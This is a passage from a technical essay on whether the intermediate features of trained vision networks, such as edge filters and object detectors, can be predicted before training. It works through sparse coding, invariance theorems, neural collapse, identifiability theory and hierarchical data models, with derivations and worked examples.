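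Physiologists had described simple cells by the 1960s, and earlier learning algorithms had failed to produce a full set of similar filters, so Olshausen and Field knew what result they hoped to find. Their hypothesis still came before the simulation, because Field had suggested sparse coding in previous papers. They write that the result "should not come as a surprise", because photographs contain local, oriented structures. In Bedau's terms, that reasoning is a shortcut, since a forecaster could have used it to predict edge filters without a training run. It doesn't give the filters' exact shape, and there may be no shortcut to such details. The learned filters covered 1.1 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling in the fineness of the stripes), against about 1.5 for simple cells, and getting the figure of 1.1 required running the algorithm.

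The derivation also doesn't transfer directly to a scene network, which is trained without a reconstruction error or a sparsity penalty. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, observe that edge filters arise in the early layers of vision models trained for efficient coding, classification and predicting the next image in a sequence. A forecaster could safely predict edge filters for almost any network trained on photographs, and knowing the network's objective would add little.

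No category such as "wheel" follows from this work. Olshausen and Field left it as a future challenge to predict unknown preferences of neurons in higher visual areas. Sparse autoencoders, which have a similar objective, do find categories such as rabbits' ears, but only by analysing the activity of a network that has already learned to represent them.

### Waves from invariance

Although waves make a poor sparse code, some networks need them for a different goal, invariance. Marchetti and colleagues prove that if certain kinds of network give the same output whenever the input undergoes one of a group of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, their weights must be Fourier features. For shifts, these features are regular waves.

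The proof is short for a signal of four numbers, x₀ to x₃, where a shift moves each number one place along and the last to the front. It uses a single unit that computes a weighted sum w · x. The weights are complex numbers, so each one amounts to a pair of real weights. The unit's output depends on the magnitude |w · x|, and no nonzero magnitude gives the same output as zero.

1. Assume that shifting the signal never changes the output. Shifting the signal one way affects the weighted sum just as shifting the weights the other way would. The shifted weights therefore give the same output as the original weights for every signal.

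2. In particular, both sets of weights give a sum of zero for the same signals. This is possible only if one set is a multiple of the other, so shifting the weights multiplies them all by some number c. A shift doesn't change the overall size of the weights, so c has magnitude 1.

3. Each weight is therefore c times the one before it, and the weights are w₀ times (1, c, c², c³). Four shifts bring the signal back to where it started, so c⁴ = 1. The only solutions are 1, −1, i and −i, where i is the square root of −1.

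For c = −1, the weights alternate between 1 and −1. The signal (3, 1, 0, 0) gives a sum of 2, and its shifted version (0, 3, 1, 0) gives −2, which has the same magnitude. For c = i, the weights are (1, i, −1, −i), which combine the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) with a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle. A signal of length d allows d such waves. If a layer has d units with mutually orthogonal weights, all d waves must appear. With fewer units, the theorem doesn't determine which waves appear.

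This derivation also came after the observation, since it was meant to explain why wave-like features are so common. But anyone who knows the group of transformations can write down the possible weights of individual units before training, without using image statistics. Marchetti and colleagues confirmed the result on random signals with groups of six and eight transformations. They trained a small network to give a signal and its transformed copy the same output, then worked out from its weights how the transformations combine. This usually worked even with added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5.

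The theorem assumes that a network is already invariant and does not show that training on a given objective produces the invariance. In the experiment, the objective included a second term that pushed the weights to be at right angles, which is one of the conditions for obtaining the full set of waves. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that most networks have real weights instead of complex ones, and that it is unclear whether the theory covers attention. They also note that networks in practice tend to learn localised versions of the waves, which the theorem does not produce. The theory also fits photographs imperfectly, because moving a camera brings new content in at one side instead of wrapping the old content around. Ignoring small shifts may well help a network that names scenes, but it would also help one that names animals or vehicles, so invariance to shifts gives no reason to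 expect an intermediate category for beds instead of one for boats.

### Neural collapse

A classifier that labels every training image correctly still has a loss above zero, because −ln p reaches zero only at p = 1. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after the network stops making errors on the training images. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and measured the activity in the last layer before the output.

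The same arrangement appeared across these collections and architectures. The activity for all training photographs of a class converged on that class's average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages became equal in length and separated by equal angles. The weights of each output unit lined up with the average of its class, and the network came to assign each photograph to the class with the nearest average.

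The angle follows from simple arithmetic. Scale the C class averages to length 1. Because they are measured from the overall average of equally large classes, they add up to zero, and so does the square of their sum. That square consists of C terms equal to 1 and C(C − 1) terms equal to the cosine of the angle between two classes, so

C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, and cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

For three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the averages point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For ten classes, it is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. For the 205 scene names, it would be −1/204, an angle just over 90 degrees, which is the widest that every pair of 205 directions can share.

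Papyan and colleagues discovered the collapse by measuring it. They say a statistician would have expected the arrangement to vary widely between networks and data sets. In their theorems, they assume the first two regularities, convergence within classes and equal angles, and derive the other two from them.

Other researchers have since derived the whole arrangement from the objective in simplified settings. Many of them use the unconstrained features model, which treats the last layer's activity for each photograph as a list of numbers that training can adjust directly. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an informal argument for a network without non-linear steps, trained with squared error from small starting weights. The labels of C classes span only C directions, and the small starting weights keep the ranks of the two weight layers equal, so the activity also ends up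 confined to C directions. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof for wide networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and a later proof that collapse is the best possible solution in regularised deep ResNets and transformers.

Under Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, neural collapse was therefore emergent relative to the theories available in 2020, but for some kinds of network it no longer is. Someone who knows only that a classifier has ten equally large classes can now predict a cosine of about −1/9.

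But that prediction is about the labels, which are not emergent categories. The unconstrained features model does not use the photographs, so its prediction is the same for bedrooms, dogs and handwritten digits. The predicted angle between "bedroom" and "hotel room" is the same as that between "bedroom" and "street", although bedrooms and hotel rooms have far more objects in common. The earlier layers could produce this arrangement by detecting beds and lamps or by detecting the textures of carpets and wallpaper, and the last layer would look the same in both cases.

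If the collapse were complete, every training photograph of a bedroom would produce the same activity in the last layer, so no readout of that layer could tell which bedrooms had a lamp. Real networks don't collapse completely. Yang and colleagues trained a network to give airplanes and dogs the same label and could still separate the two. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training photographs but reports that it fails on test photographs in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

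Squared error also leads to a similar arrangement, so the specific objective matters less than it first appears. Nam and colleagues argue that the layered structure of networks drives the effect, since each layer's weights scale how fast the others change. If they are right, neural collapse depends on the architecture as well as on the task of telling classes apart.

### Recovering the variables behind an image

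Identifiability theory is more directly relevant to the intermediate categories. It assumes that some process g generates every image x from hidden variables z, such as an object's position and colour or the direction of the light, so that x = g(z). A training method identifies these variables if the network's output is a simple function of z when the loss is as low as possible.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove such a result for a common contrastive objective. Let f(x) be the network's output for an image, x̃ a related image, such as an altered version of x, and x⁻ any of a set of unrelated images. The loss is

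L = −ln [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)) ],

where the sum runs over the unrelated images and τ is a constant. The loss is low if f(x) is much more similar to f(x̃) than to the other outputs.

The main theorem assumes that the hidden variables form a point z on a sphere, that all points are equally likely, and that two different points never give the same image. It also assumes that the hidden variables z̃ of the related image lie near z, with a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so they are equally likely to differ from z in any direction along the sphere. Finally, it assumes that the number of unrelated images is unlimited and that training finds the lowest possible loss.

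Under these conditions, the loss compares two probability distributions for the related image, the true one and the one implied by the network. It is lowest when they agree, which requires f(x)·f(x̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ for every pair. The network then preserves all angles between points on the sphere. The only smooth maps that do this are rotations and reflections, possibly combined with a change of scale, so f(x) = Az, where A is a matrix of that kind.

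This result predicts directions, but not what any single unit will represent. If one hidden variable is the width of a bed and another is the brightness of the room, the network's output must contain a direction for each. Every unit may still mix the two, just as units in the rotated scene network mixed beds and lamps. Zimmermann and colleagues need further assumptions to predict what each unit represents. If the hidden variables fill a box instead of a sphere, and differences between related images follow certain distributions that are not the same in every direction, each unit matches one variable, apart from its sign and scale. But the objective must suit the distribution, so the designer of the training must know something about how the images arose.

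They tested the theory on artificial data with ten hidden variables, using a random network as g. When the assumptions held, a linear map from the trained network's output accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the hidden variables, compared with 67 per cent from the raw data. It still accounted for at least 98 per cent in seven of the tests. Matching individual units to individual variables was less robust. The average correlation was 98.6 per cent in one case that met the assumptions, but fell to between 44 and 60 per cent in three cases where the space was unbounded and a distribution was the same in every direction.

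Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extend the theory to classification. They assume that each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere and that the hidden variables of its images scatter around this centre with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). For two equally common classes, c and c′, the true log-odds are then

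ln p(c|x) − ln p(c′|x) = κ (v_c − v_c′)·z.

A classifier with output weights w_c computes its own log-odds between classes c and c′ as (w_c − w_c′)·f(x). At the lowest loss, the two expressions agree for every pair of classes. If the differences between the centres span every dimension of z, a linear readout can recover all the hidden variables from f(x). With 205 scene names, there are at most 204 independent differences, so at most 204 dimensions can be recovered this way. A hidden variable that has no bearing on the scene's name, such as the pattern on a lampshade, need not be recoverable.

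Reizinger and colleagues reach this result through DIET, a self-supervised method that gives every training photograph its own label. They prove that the output weights for two photographs of the same class become equal, although the labels don't indicate which photographs belong together. On this theory, a network could form a category for bedrooms without seeing the word. They also argue that, if the assumptions hold, classification can recover the hidden variables whether or not the labels are meaningful, so the particular labels would matter less than the variation in the images.

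Reizinger and colleagues' result and neural collapse apply under different conditions, so a layer can preserve the differences between bedrooms in one case and erase them in the other. In their model, the classes overlap, so even the best classifier gives probabilities below 1. Collapse occurs when a network fits a finite set of labels almost perfectly and the probability it gives each correct label approaches 1. Training a scene network for longer could therefore move it from conditions like those in the model towards collapse.

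The assumptions fit photographs only loosely. A wardrobe can hide a suitcase completely, so a room with the suitcase and a room without it can give the same photograph. One photograph may contain no beds and another three, which is hard to represent as a fixed list of smoothly varying quantities. Cropping and recolouring an image can remove a lamp or change its colour but never turn it into a chair, so related images do not differ equally in every direction. The artificial tests show that the conclusion can hold even when the distributions differ from those assumed, but Zimmermann and colleagues ensured that g was invertible in those tests, so the tests do not cover hidden objects.

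Nobody can check the result directly on ordinary photographs, because their true hidden variables are inaccessible, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. Reizinger and colleagues used stand-ins for these variables and report that linear readouts could recover the stand-ins from networks trained on ImageNet. They present their theory as an explanation for linear directions that other researchers had already found. They also cite evidence that some features are not linear. An object's pose is probably one of these, because a full turn returns the object to its starting orientation.

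A forecaster can use either theorem to predict a feature for wheels only after including wheels among the hidden variables. If wheel size is one of those variables, the theorems imply that the network's output has a direction for it. But the same image could also be generated from variables for edges and surfaces, with none for wheels. The theorems also describe only the representation that feeds the objective. They do not determine which layer first represents wheels, or whether any earlier layer has a unit for them.

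### Features and average gradients

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a formula that does apply to the inner layers, in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. For a layer with weight matrix W, it is roughly

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where f is the network's output, xᵢ is the layer's input for the i-th of n training examples, and ∇f lists how much the output would change with a small increase in each input. The left side measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input, and the right side measures how strongly the final output depends on that direction. If the output depends only on the first of two inputs, with a slope of 1, the right side is a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The formula then implies that the layer ignores the second input.

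Researchers can test the formula by computing both sides in a trained network and correlating their entries. However, W affects both sides, which can itself produce a high correlation. If f(x) = g(Wx), the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, so the right side equals WᵀMW, where M is the average of ∇g∇gᵀ. Whenever M is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the two sides match whatever W is, and this could happen even with random weights. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with that of an untrained network before concluding that training shaped the features in this way.

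A more basic problem with using the formula to forecast is that its right side contains the gradients of the trained network. For a simple artificial task, a forecaster could replace f with the correct rule and calculate the gradients on paper, but nobody has such a rule for recognising a bedroom from its pixels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also use the formula to build a learning machine that repeatedly fits a predictor, computes its average gradients and reweights the inputs accordingly. This method avoids training a neural network by gradient descent, but it still learns from the labelled examples, so it would count as a pilot run under the rules of a fair test.

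Even with the correct gradients, the formula would predict only the matrix WᵀW. Rotating a layer's units leaves this matrix unchanged, so the formula cannot determine which unit responds to what. It could show that the output depends on a certain direction in the layer's input, but someone would still have to look at photographs that score high along that direction to find out whether it corresponds to wheels.

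## Theory: intermediate categories in data built from parts

The theorems about hidden variables predict a direction for wheels only if someone has already listed wheels among the variables. A better theory would derive the categories from facts that people can collect before training, such as which things share properties or which parts occur together. Researchers have done this for very simple networks and for artificial data with a known hierarchy.

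### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that learns the properties of living things. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the target is a list of its properties. The network has two layers of weights and no ReLU, so its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same outputs, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

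The following example, adapted from theirs, has four items and seven properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and its singular value measures the strength of the pairing. Here we can compute the singular values by counting shared properties. Every item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its kingdom, and shares one with each member of the other kingdom. For the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats all four items alike, the counts give 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, they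 give 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the canary from the salmon, they give 3 − 2 = 1, and the split between oak and rose also gives 1. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers, √7, √3, 1 and 1.

Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns a mode with singular value s in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the mode's small initial strength. Without the logarithm, the network would learn the animal–plant split √3 ≈ 1.7 times sooner than the splits within each kingdom. If ε is 0.001, the times are 4.3τ and 6.9τ, a ratio of 1.6. The derivation assumes small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs.

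Each mode stays weak for a while and then grows quickly. At time 3τ, the animal–plant mode has reached 95 per cent of its final strength and the canary–salmon mode only 29 per cent, so the network separates animals from plants but hardly distinguishes the two animals. This delay causes a predictable error. In the finished network, the score for "the salmon flies" is zero, the sum of 0.25 from the mode that all the items share, 0.25 from the animal–plant mode and −0.5 from the canary–salmon mode. A network that has learned everything except the canary–salmon mode therefore gives the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying. Saxe and colleagues found the same temporary error in their own version of the example.

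A network with only one layer of weights learns all the modes at about the same time. The table of properties therefore determines which distinctions a network learns, but the order in which it learns them also depends on its architecture.

### Categories that no single property marks

"Animal" is barely an emergent category in this example, because the target "moves" applies to exactly the two animals. Saxe and colleagues also analysed categories that no single target identifies. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 items form a hidden category, and that its members have each of 40 properties, out of 1,600, with probability 0.6. Every other pairing of item and property occurs with probability 0.2. Each of the 40 properties then belongs to about 24 members and 192 outsiders, so none of them identifies the category on its own.

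Whether the network learns the category depends on a quantity that Saxe and colleagues call its coherence,

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f),

where p and q are the two probabilities, Kₒ and K_f are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and Nₒ and N_f are the totals. The network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less, and learns it better the further C rises above 1. In the example, the first factor is 1 and C is 1,600/1,265, or 1.26. With 30 items and 30 properties, C would be 0.71 and the network would miss the category.

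Anyone who knows these numbers can calculate the result without training a network, so such a category is not weakly emergent. The formula also predicts which categories will not appear, something explanations based on usefulness rarely do.

The rule that networks learn broad distinctions first has exceptions. Saxe and colleagues describe data in which the categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, differ so much that the distinctions between them have the largest singular values. The network then learns this level before the broader one. Predicting the order would therefore require calculating the singular values for the specific dataset.

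The theory cannot predict single units, because it determines the activity of the middle layer only up to a rotation. Two networks that start from different small weights end up with different units but nearly the same similarities between items. If the starting weights are large, even the similarities can differ, although both networks give the same answers.

### From linear networks to ordinary ones

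Nam and colleagues argue that this learning in stages also occurs in networks with ReLUs. One of the studies they review used an artificial problem made of many separate tasks, some much more frequent than others. The researchers built a simple model in which the solution to each task was a ready-made feature, and they calibrated it on the first task a two-layer ReLU network learned. The model then closely predicted when the network learned the remaining tasks. This is good evidence that the theory can predict timing, but the researchers had to supply the features themselves.

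An experiment with real photographs fits the theory too. When Yang and colleagues randomly split each of ten classes in two, their network first formed ten clusters instead of 20. The two halves of a class differ only by chance, so the modes that separate them should be very weak.

The theory is hard to apply to scenes mainly because it gives each item its own input. The network receives "canary" directly and never has to recognise a canary in a photograph. A bed can be light or dark and can appear anywhere in a picture, so no weighted sum of pixel values detects beds in general. To predict a bed detector, a theory has to explain how a network learns to group very different patterns of pixels together.

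### A hierarchy of interchangeable versions

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with artificial data from the random hierarchy model. A class generates a short sequence of high-level features, much as "bedroom" might generate a bed and a lamp. Each feature generates a sequence of sub-features, and so on for L levels. The features are arbitrary symbols, connected by rules chosen at random.

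Every class or feature has m interchangeable versions, each consisting of s symbols from the level below. The versions are equally likely, and no sequence is a version of more than one class or feature. In training, the network receives only the bottom-level symbols and the class label, so the symbols in between are emergent categories if the network comes to represent them.

Suppose there are eight classes and eight symbols at each level, and each class and each symbol above the lowest level has eight versions, each made of two symbols from the level below. With three levels, an input is eight symbols long, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A network that learned which pairs are interchangeable could replace each pair with one symbol, shortening the input from eight symbols to four. Repeating this twice more would give the class.

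The class labels contain enough information to identify the interchangeable pairs. Suppose that wheels in photographs are either spoked or solid, and that the type of wheel doesn't depend on the scene. If 70 per cent of the photographs with a spoked wheel have the label "street", the same is true of those with a solid wheel. For dinner plates, the figure might be 5 per cent. Training a network to predict the label therefore favours treating the two kinds of wheel alike, and treating plates differently even though they are also round.

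### How many examples it takes

In a small training set, chance can hide these similarities. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how many examples are enough by comparing the signal with the noise. Let n be the number of classes and v the number of symbols at each level.

1. Choose a class and a place in the input that holds one bottom-level sequence. A chain of L choices among m versions determines the sequence there, so there are mᴸ chains.

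2. There are mv different sequences, so each one results from mᴸ/(mv) chains on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs between classes by a fraction of about 1/√(mᴸ/(mv)). This difference is the signal.

3. Among P training examples, about P/(nmv) belong to a given class and have a given sequence in that place. Chance changes this count by a fraction of about 1/√(P/(nmv)), which is the noise.

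4. The signal and the noise are equal when P = nmᴸ.

With eight classes and eight versions, this gives 8 × 8² = 512 examples for two levels and 8 × 8³ = 4,096 for three. The 4,096 examples are about 0.02% of the possible inputs. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so it predicts the growth in the number of examples more accurately than the number itself.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on many versions of the problem. They counted the examples each network needed to bring its error on new inputs below a tenth of the error from guessing, and the counts closely followed nmᴸ. Deep networks without convolution gave similar results. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, so depth matters here as well.

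### Testing the hidden layers

A network could reach a low error without representing the hidden symbols, so Cagnetta and colleagues also tested its layers. They replaced every sequence at a given level with another version of the same symbol, which changes the input but not the class or any higher symbol. For each layer, they computed

S = (average squared change after the replacement) / (average squared difference between unrelated inputs).

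If S is 1, swapping one version for another changes the layer's activity as much as switching to an unrelated input does. If S is 0, the layer gives the same response to all versions.

In the second layer, S fell from near 1 towards 0 as the training set grew. The drop came at different training-set sizes for different problems, but at about the same multiple of nmᴸ. In the example with eight classes and three levels, the network learned to ignore the differences between versions at every level at about the same training-set size. The second layer ignored differences between the lowest-level versions, the third layer those one level higher, and so on.

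These results predict which categories arise, how many examples a network needs to learn them and which layers contain them. The prediction about layers depends partly on the architecture, because the windows of the convolutional networks exactly matched the sequences in the data. The test measures the activity of a whole layer, so it does not show that any hidden symbol has its own unit.

The theoretical explanation is less complete than the experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a two-layer network that receives one sequence at a time, and show that after a single step of gradient descent on enough examples, it responds in the same way to interchangeable sequences. For deep networks trained over many steps, they rely on the close match between the formula and the experimental results.

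Another experiment removed the correlations between short sequences and class labels but kept the hierarchy. Even networks whose architecture suited the hierarchy did little better than guessing after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Knowing that scenes consist of objects and objects of parts is therefore not enough to predict that a network will represent the parts. The parts also have to be statistically related to the target.

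### The same data with different objectives

With artificial data, researchers can change the objective while keeping the data fixed. The results depend on how many steps in the hierarchy separate a hidden symbol from the target. Each step the network has not yet learned mixes m versions together and multiplies the number of examples required by m.

A class label is at the top of the hierarchy, so the lowest hidden symbols are the furthest from it and the hardest to learn. A network with enough examples to learn those symbols also has enough to learn the rest, so all the levels appear together.

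The order is different when the target is a symbol at the bottom. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted examples and can then generate new ones. They generated 1,024 sequences from each model and checked them against the rules of each level. Sequences from models trained on few examples followed only the lowest rules, and each further level required about m times as many examples. The models' internal activity also became insensitive to exchanges at progressively higher levels. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), the number of training steps needed grows in the same proportion, so a model also learns the levels in this order during a single training run. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) likewise found that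 transformers trained on sequences from a grammar learned the levels closest to the visible symbols faster.

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) adds an objective whose target changes during training. In data2vec, a student network receives a sequence with some symbols hidden and predicts a teacher network's internal activity at the hidden positions. The teacher receives the whole sequence, and its weights follow the student's, as in DINO. At first, the teacher's activity mostly reflects the visible symbols. Once the student has grouped interchangeable sequences, the teacher's activity also reflects those groups, and the student can use them to find the next level. The distance between what the student has learned and what it has to predict stays the same, so every level needs only about vm³ examples.

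Korchinski and colleagues tested this with a four-level hierarchy. The number of examples that data2vec needed grew roughly as m²·⁸. For a transformer of the same size trained to fill in hidden symbols, it grew as m⁵, as the theory predicts. They prove the vm³ result for a clustering algorithm, but their explanation of data2vec relies on assumptions about what gradient descent learns.

The table shows approximately how many examples it takes for a network to represent the hidden symbols at each level, with levels counted from the bottom. The numbers are calculated from the formulas for a hierarchy of five levels with eight classes, eight symbols at each level and four versions of each symbol.

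| Level of the hidden symbols | Naming the class | Filling in hidden symbols | Predicting a teacher's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 512 |

With 4,000 examples, a network trained to name the class should have none of these categories, one trained to fill in symbols should have the lowest two levels, and one trained to predict a teacher's activity should have all four. With 40,000 examples, all three networks should have the same categories. Someone predicting the categories from the data would therefore need to know the objective only for the smaller training set.

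The objective can also determine whether the categories appear at all. In the earlier example with eight versions, every possible sequence of eight symbols is valid and equally likely, so unlabelled examples look like random noise, and no number of them would reveal the hidden symbols. With class labels, the network can find the same symbols from about 4,096 examples. Korchinski and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that some sequences never occur.

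This theory may explain why MAE, which fills in hidden pixels, binds objects more weakly than DINOv2, which matches a teacher's output. Korchinski and colleagues place DINO in the same family as data2vec, though they analyse only data2vec. If the theory holds for photographs, DINOv2 should need fewer images than MAE to acquire high-level categories. The binding results came before the theory, so they are not a proper test of it. A proper test would be to train models with each objective on the same photographs, in amounts from a few thousand to many millions, and check whether the gap between them narrows as the theory predicts.

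### The order of detectors in photographs

Favero and colleagues looked for the predicted order in a diffusion model trained on small ImageNet photographs. Early in training, its pictures contained only textures. After about 10,000 steps, they contained shapes that looked like objects or parts, and later whole objects in coherent scenes. To measure this progression, they passed real and generated pictures through a pretrained ResNet-18. As the diffusion model trained, the ResNet's activations for the two sets became similar first in its early layers and later in its deeper ones.

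This fits the prediction that local structure comes before global structure. But the measurement describes the pictures the diffusion model generates, as represented by a different network, so it does not show when the diffusion model itself acquired a category for beds or wheels.

The training snapshots from Network Dissection are more direct evidence, because Zhou and colleagues examined units inside the scene network. Object and part detectors began to appear in the fifth layer at about 10,000 steps, roughly one pass through the photographs. Almost every photograph before that point was new to the network, so the number of steps roughly measures how many different photographs it had been trained on. It is therefore reasonable to compare these results with theories about training-set size.

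Zhou and colleagues found no general tendency for units in the fifth layer to become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. Object and part detectors began to appear at about the same time, which agrees with the random hierarchy model, in which a network trained on class labels learns all the levels together. This is weak support, though, because the snapshots cover only the fifth layer. Texture detectors may have appeared much earlier in the lower layers, in which case the network as a whole would have learned from the bottom up. Snapshots of all five layers would distinguish the two possibilities.

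Some units settled early. One detected snowy mountains by step 2,446, after about 626,000 photographs. Two others detected roads first, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests that this happened because roads and runways separate outdoor scenes from indoor ones, and cars and aeroplanes then separate some outdoor scenes from others. But one could also have explained the opposite order, by arguing that cars and aeroplanes identify their scenes more reliably than a strip of grey ground does. Zhou and colleagues followed only six units as examples, so it is also unclear how common such changes are.

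To turn the explanation into a prediction, a forecaster could use photographs with outlined objects to tabulate how often each object appears in each kind of scene. The singular values of this table would give an expected order of learning before training starts. However, the calculation assumes the network can already recognise the objects. It might predict when a network starts to use beds to name bedrooms, but not how the network learns to detect beds in pixels.

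### The hierarchy of natural images is unknown

Researchers can predict the intermediate categories in the random hierarchy model because they wrote the hierarchy themselves. Nobody has a list of the levels, symbols and versions that make up photographs, so predictions for photographs depend on what parts the researcher assumes they contain. For example, assuming that bedrooms consist of beds and lamps leads to different predicted categories than assuming that they consist of surfaces and textures.

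The formula for the number of examples is also hard to test without a known hierarchy. The scene network had 205 classes, and its object detectors began to appear after about 2.56 million photographs. Setting nmᴸ to that number gives mᴸ ≈ 12,500. Three levels with about 23 versions each would fit, as would four levels with about 11 or five levels with about 7, and none of these is obviously absurd. Cagnetta and colleagues made a similar estimate for CIFAR-10. They assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 versions, which gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 photographs. They consider this comparable to what modern networks need. With four levels, the upper end would have been about 500,000.

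Photographs also violate several of the model's assumptions. The hierarchy has a fixed shape, so every class has the same number of features in the same places, whereas a bedroom may have one bed or three. A sequence belongs to only one symbol, but a patch of brown fur could be part of a dog or a rug. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that all valid examples are equally likely in the basic model. Real beds, however, come in a few common forms and many unusual ones, and a network might learn to group the common forms long before the others. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that unequal frequencies could produce several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one.

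The model's rules are random, so a feature is related to a class only because chance makes some sequences slightly more frequent in one class than in another. Beds are related to bedrooms because people sleep there, and this connection is much stronger than chance would produce. A network may therefore need far fewer photographs to find beds than a calculation from m and L suggests.

One way around these problems is to find the hierarchy in the data, as Korchinski and colleagues do for artificial sequences with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm records which symbols tend to occur near each sequence, groups sequences that have similar neighbours, replaces each group with a new symbol, and repeats. It does not need names for the groups, so it could in principle predict a category that no existing word describes. But they applied it only to sequences whose hierarchy has a fixed shape, and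 in photographs it is unclear where one part ends and the next begins. Using the algorithm would also count as a pilot run.

Another approach would drop the formula but keep the idea that networks group patterns with the same statistical relation to the target. With enough outlined photographs, a forecaster could measure that relation directly by counting how often brass lamps, paper lamps and wall lamps appear in each of the 205 kinds of scene. The theory would predict a shared lamp category if the three distributions are nearly the same, and separate categories if wall lamps appear mostly in corridors. To test this, researchers could replace one kind of lamp with another in the same photograph and measure how much each layer's activity changes, as Cagnetta and colleagues did with their symbols. The forecaster would still have to choose to count lamps, but could then learn from the data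 that the choice was wrong.
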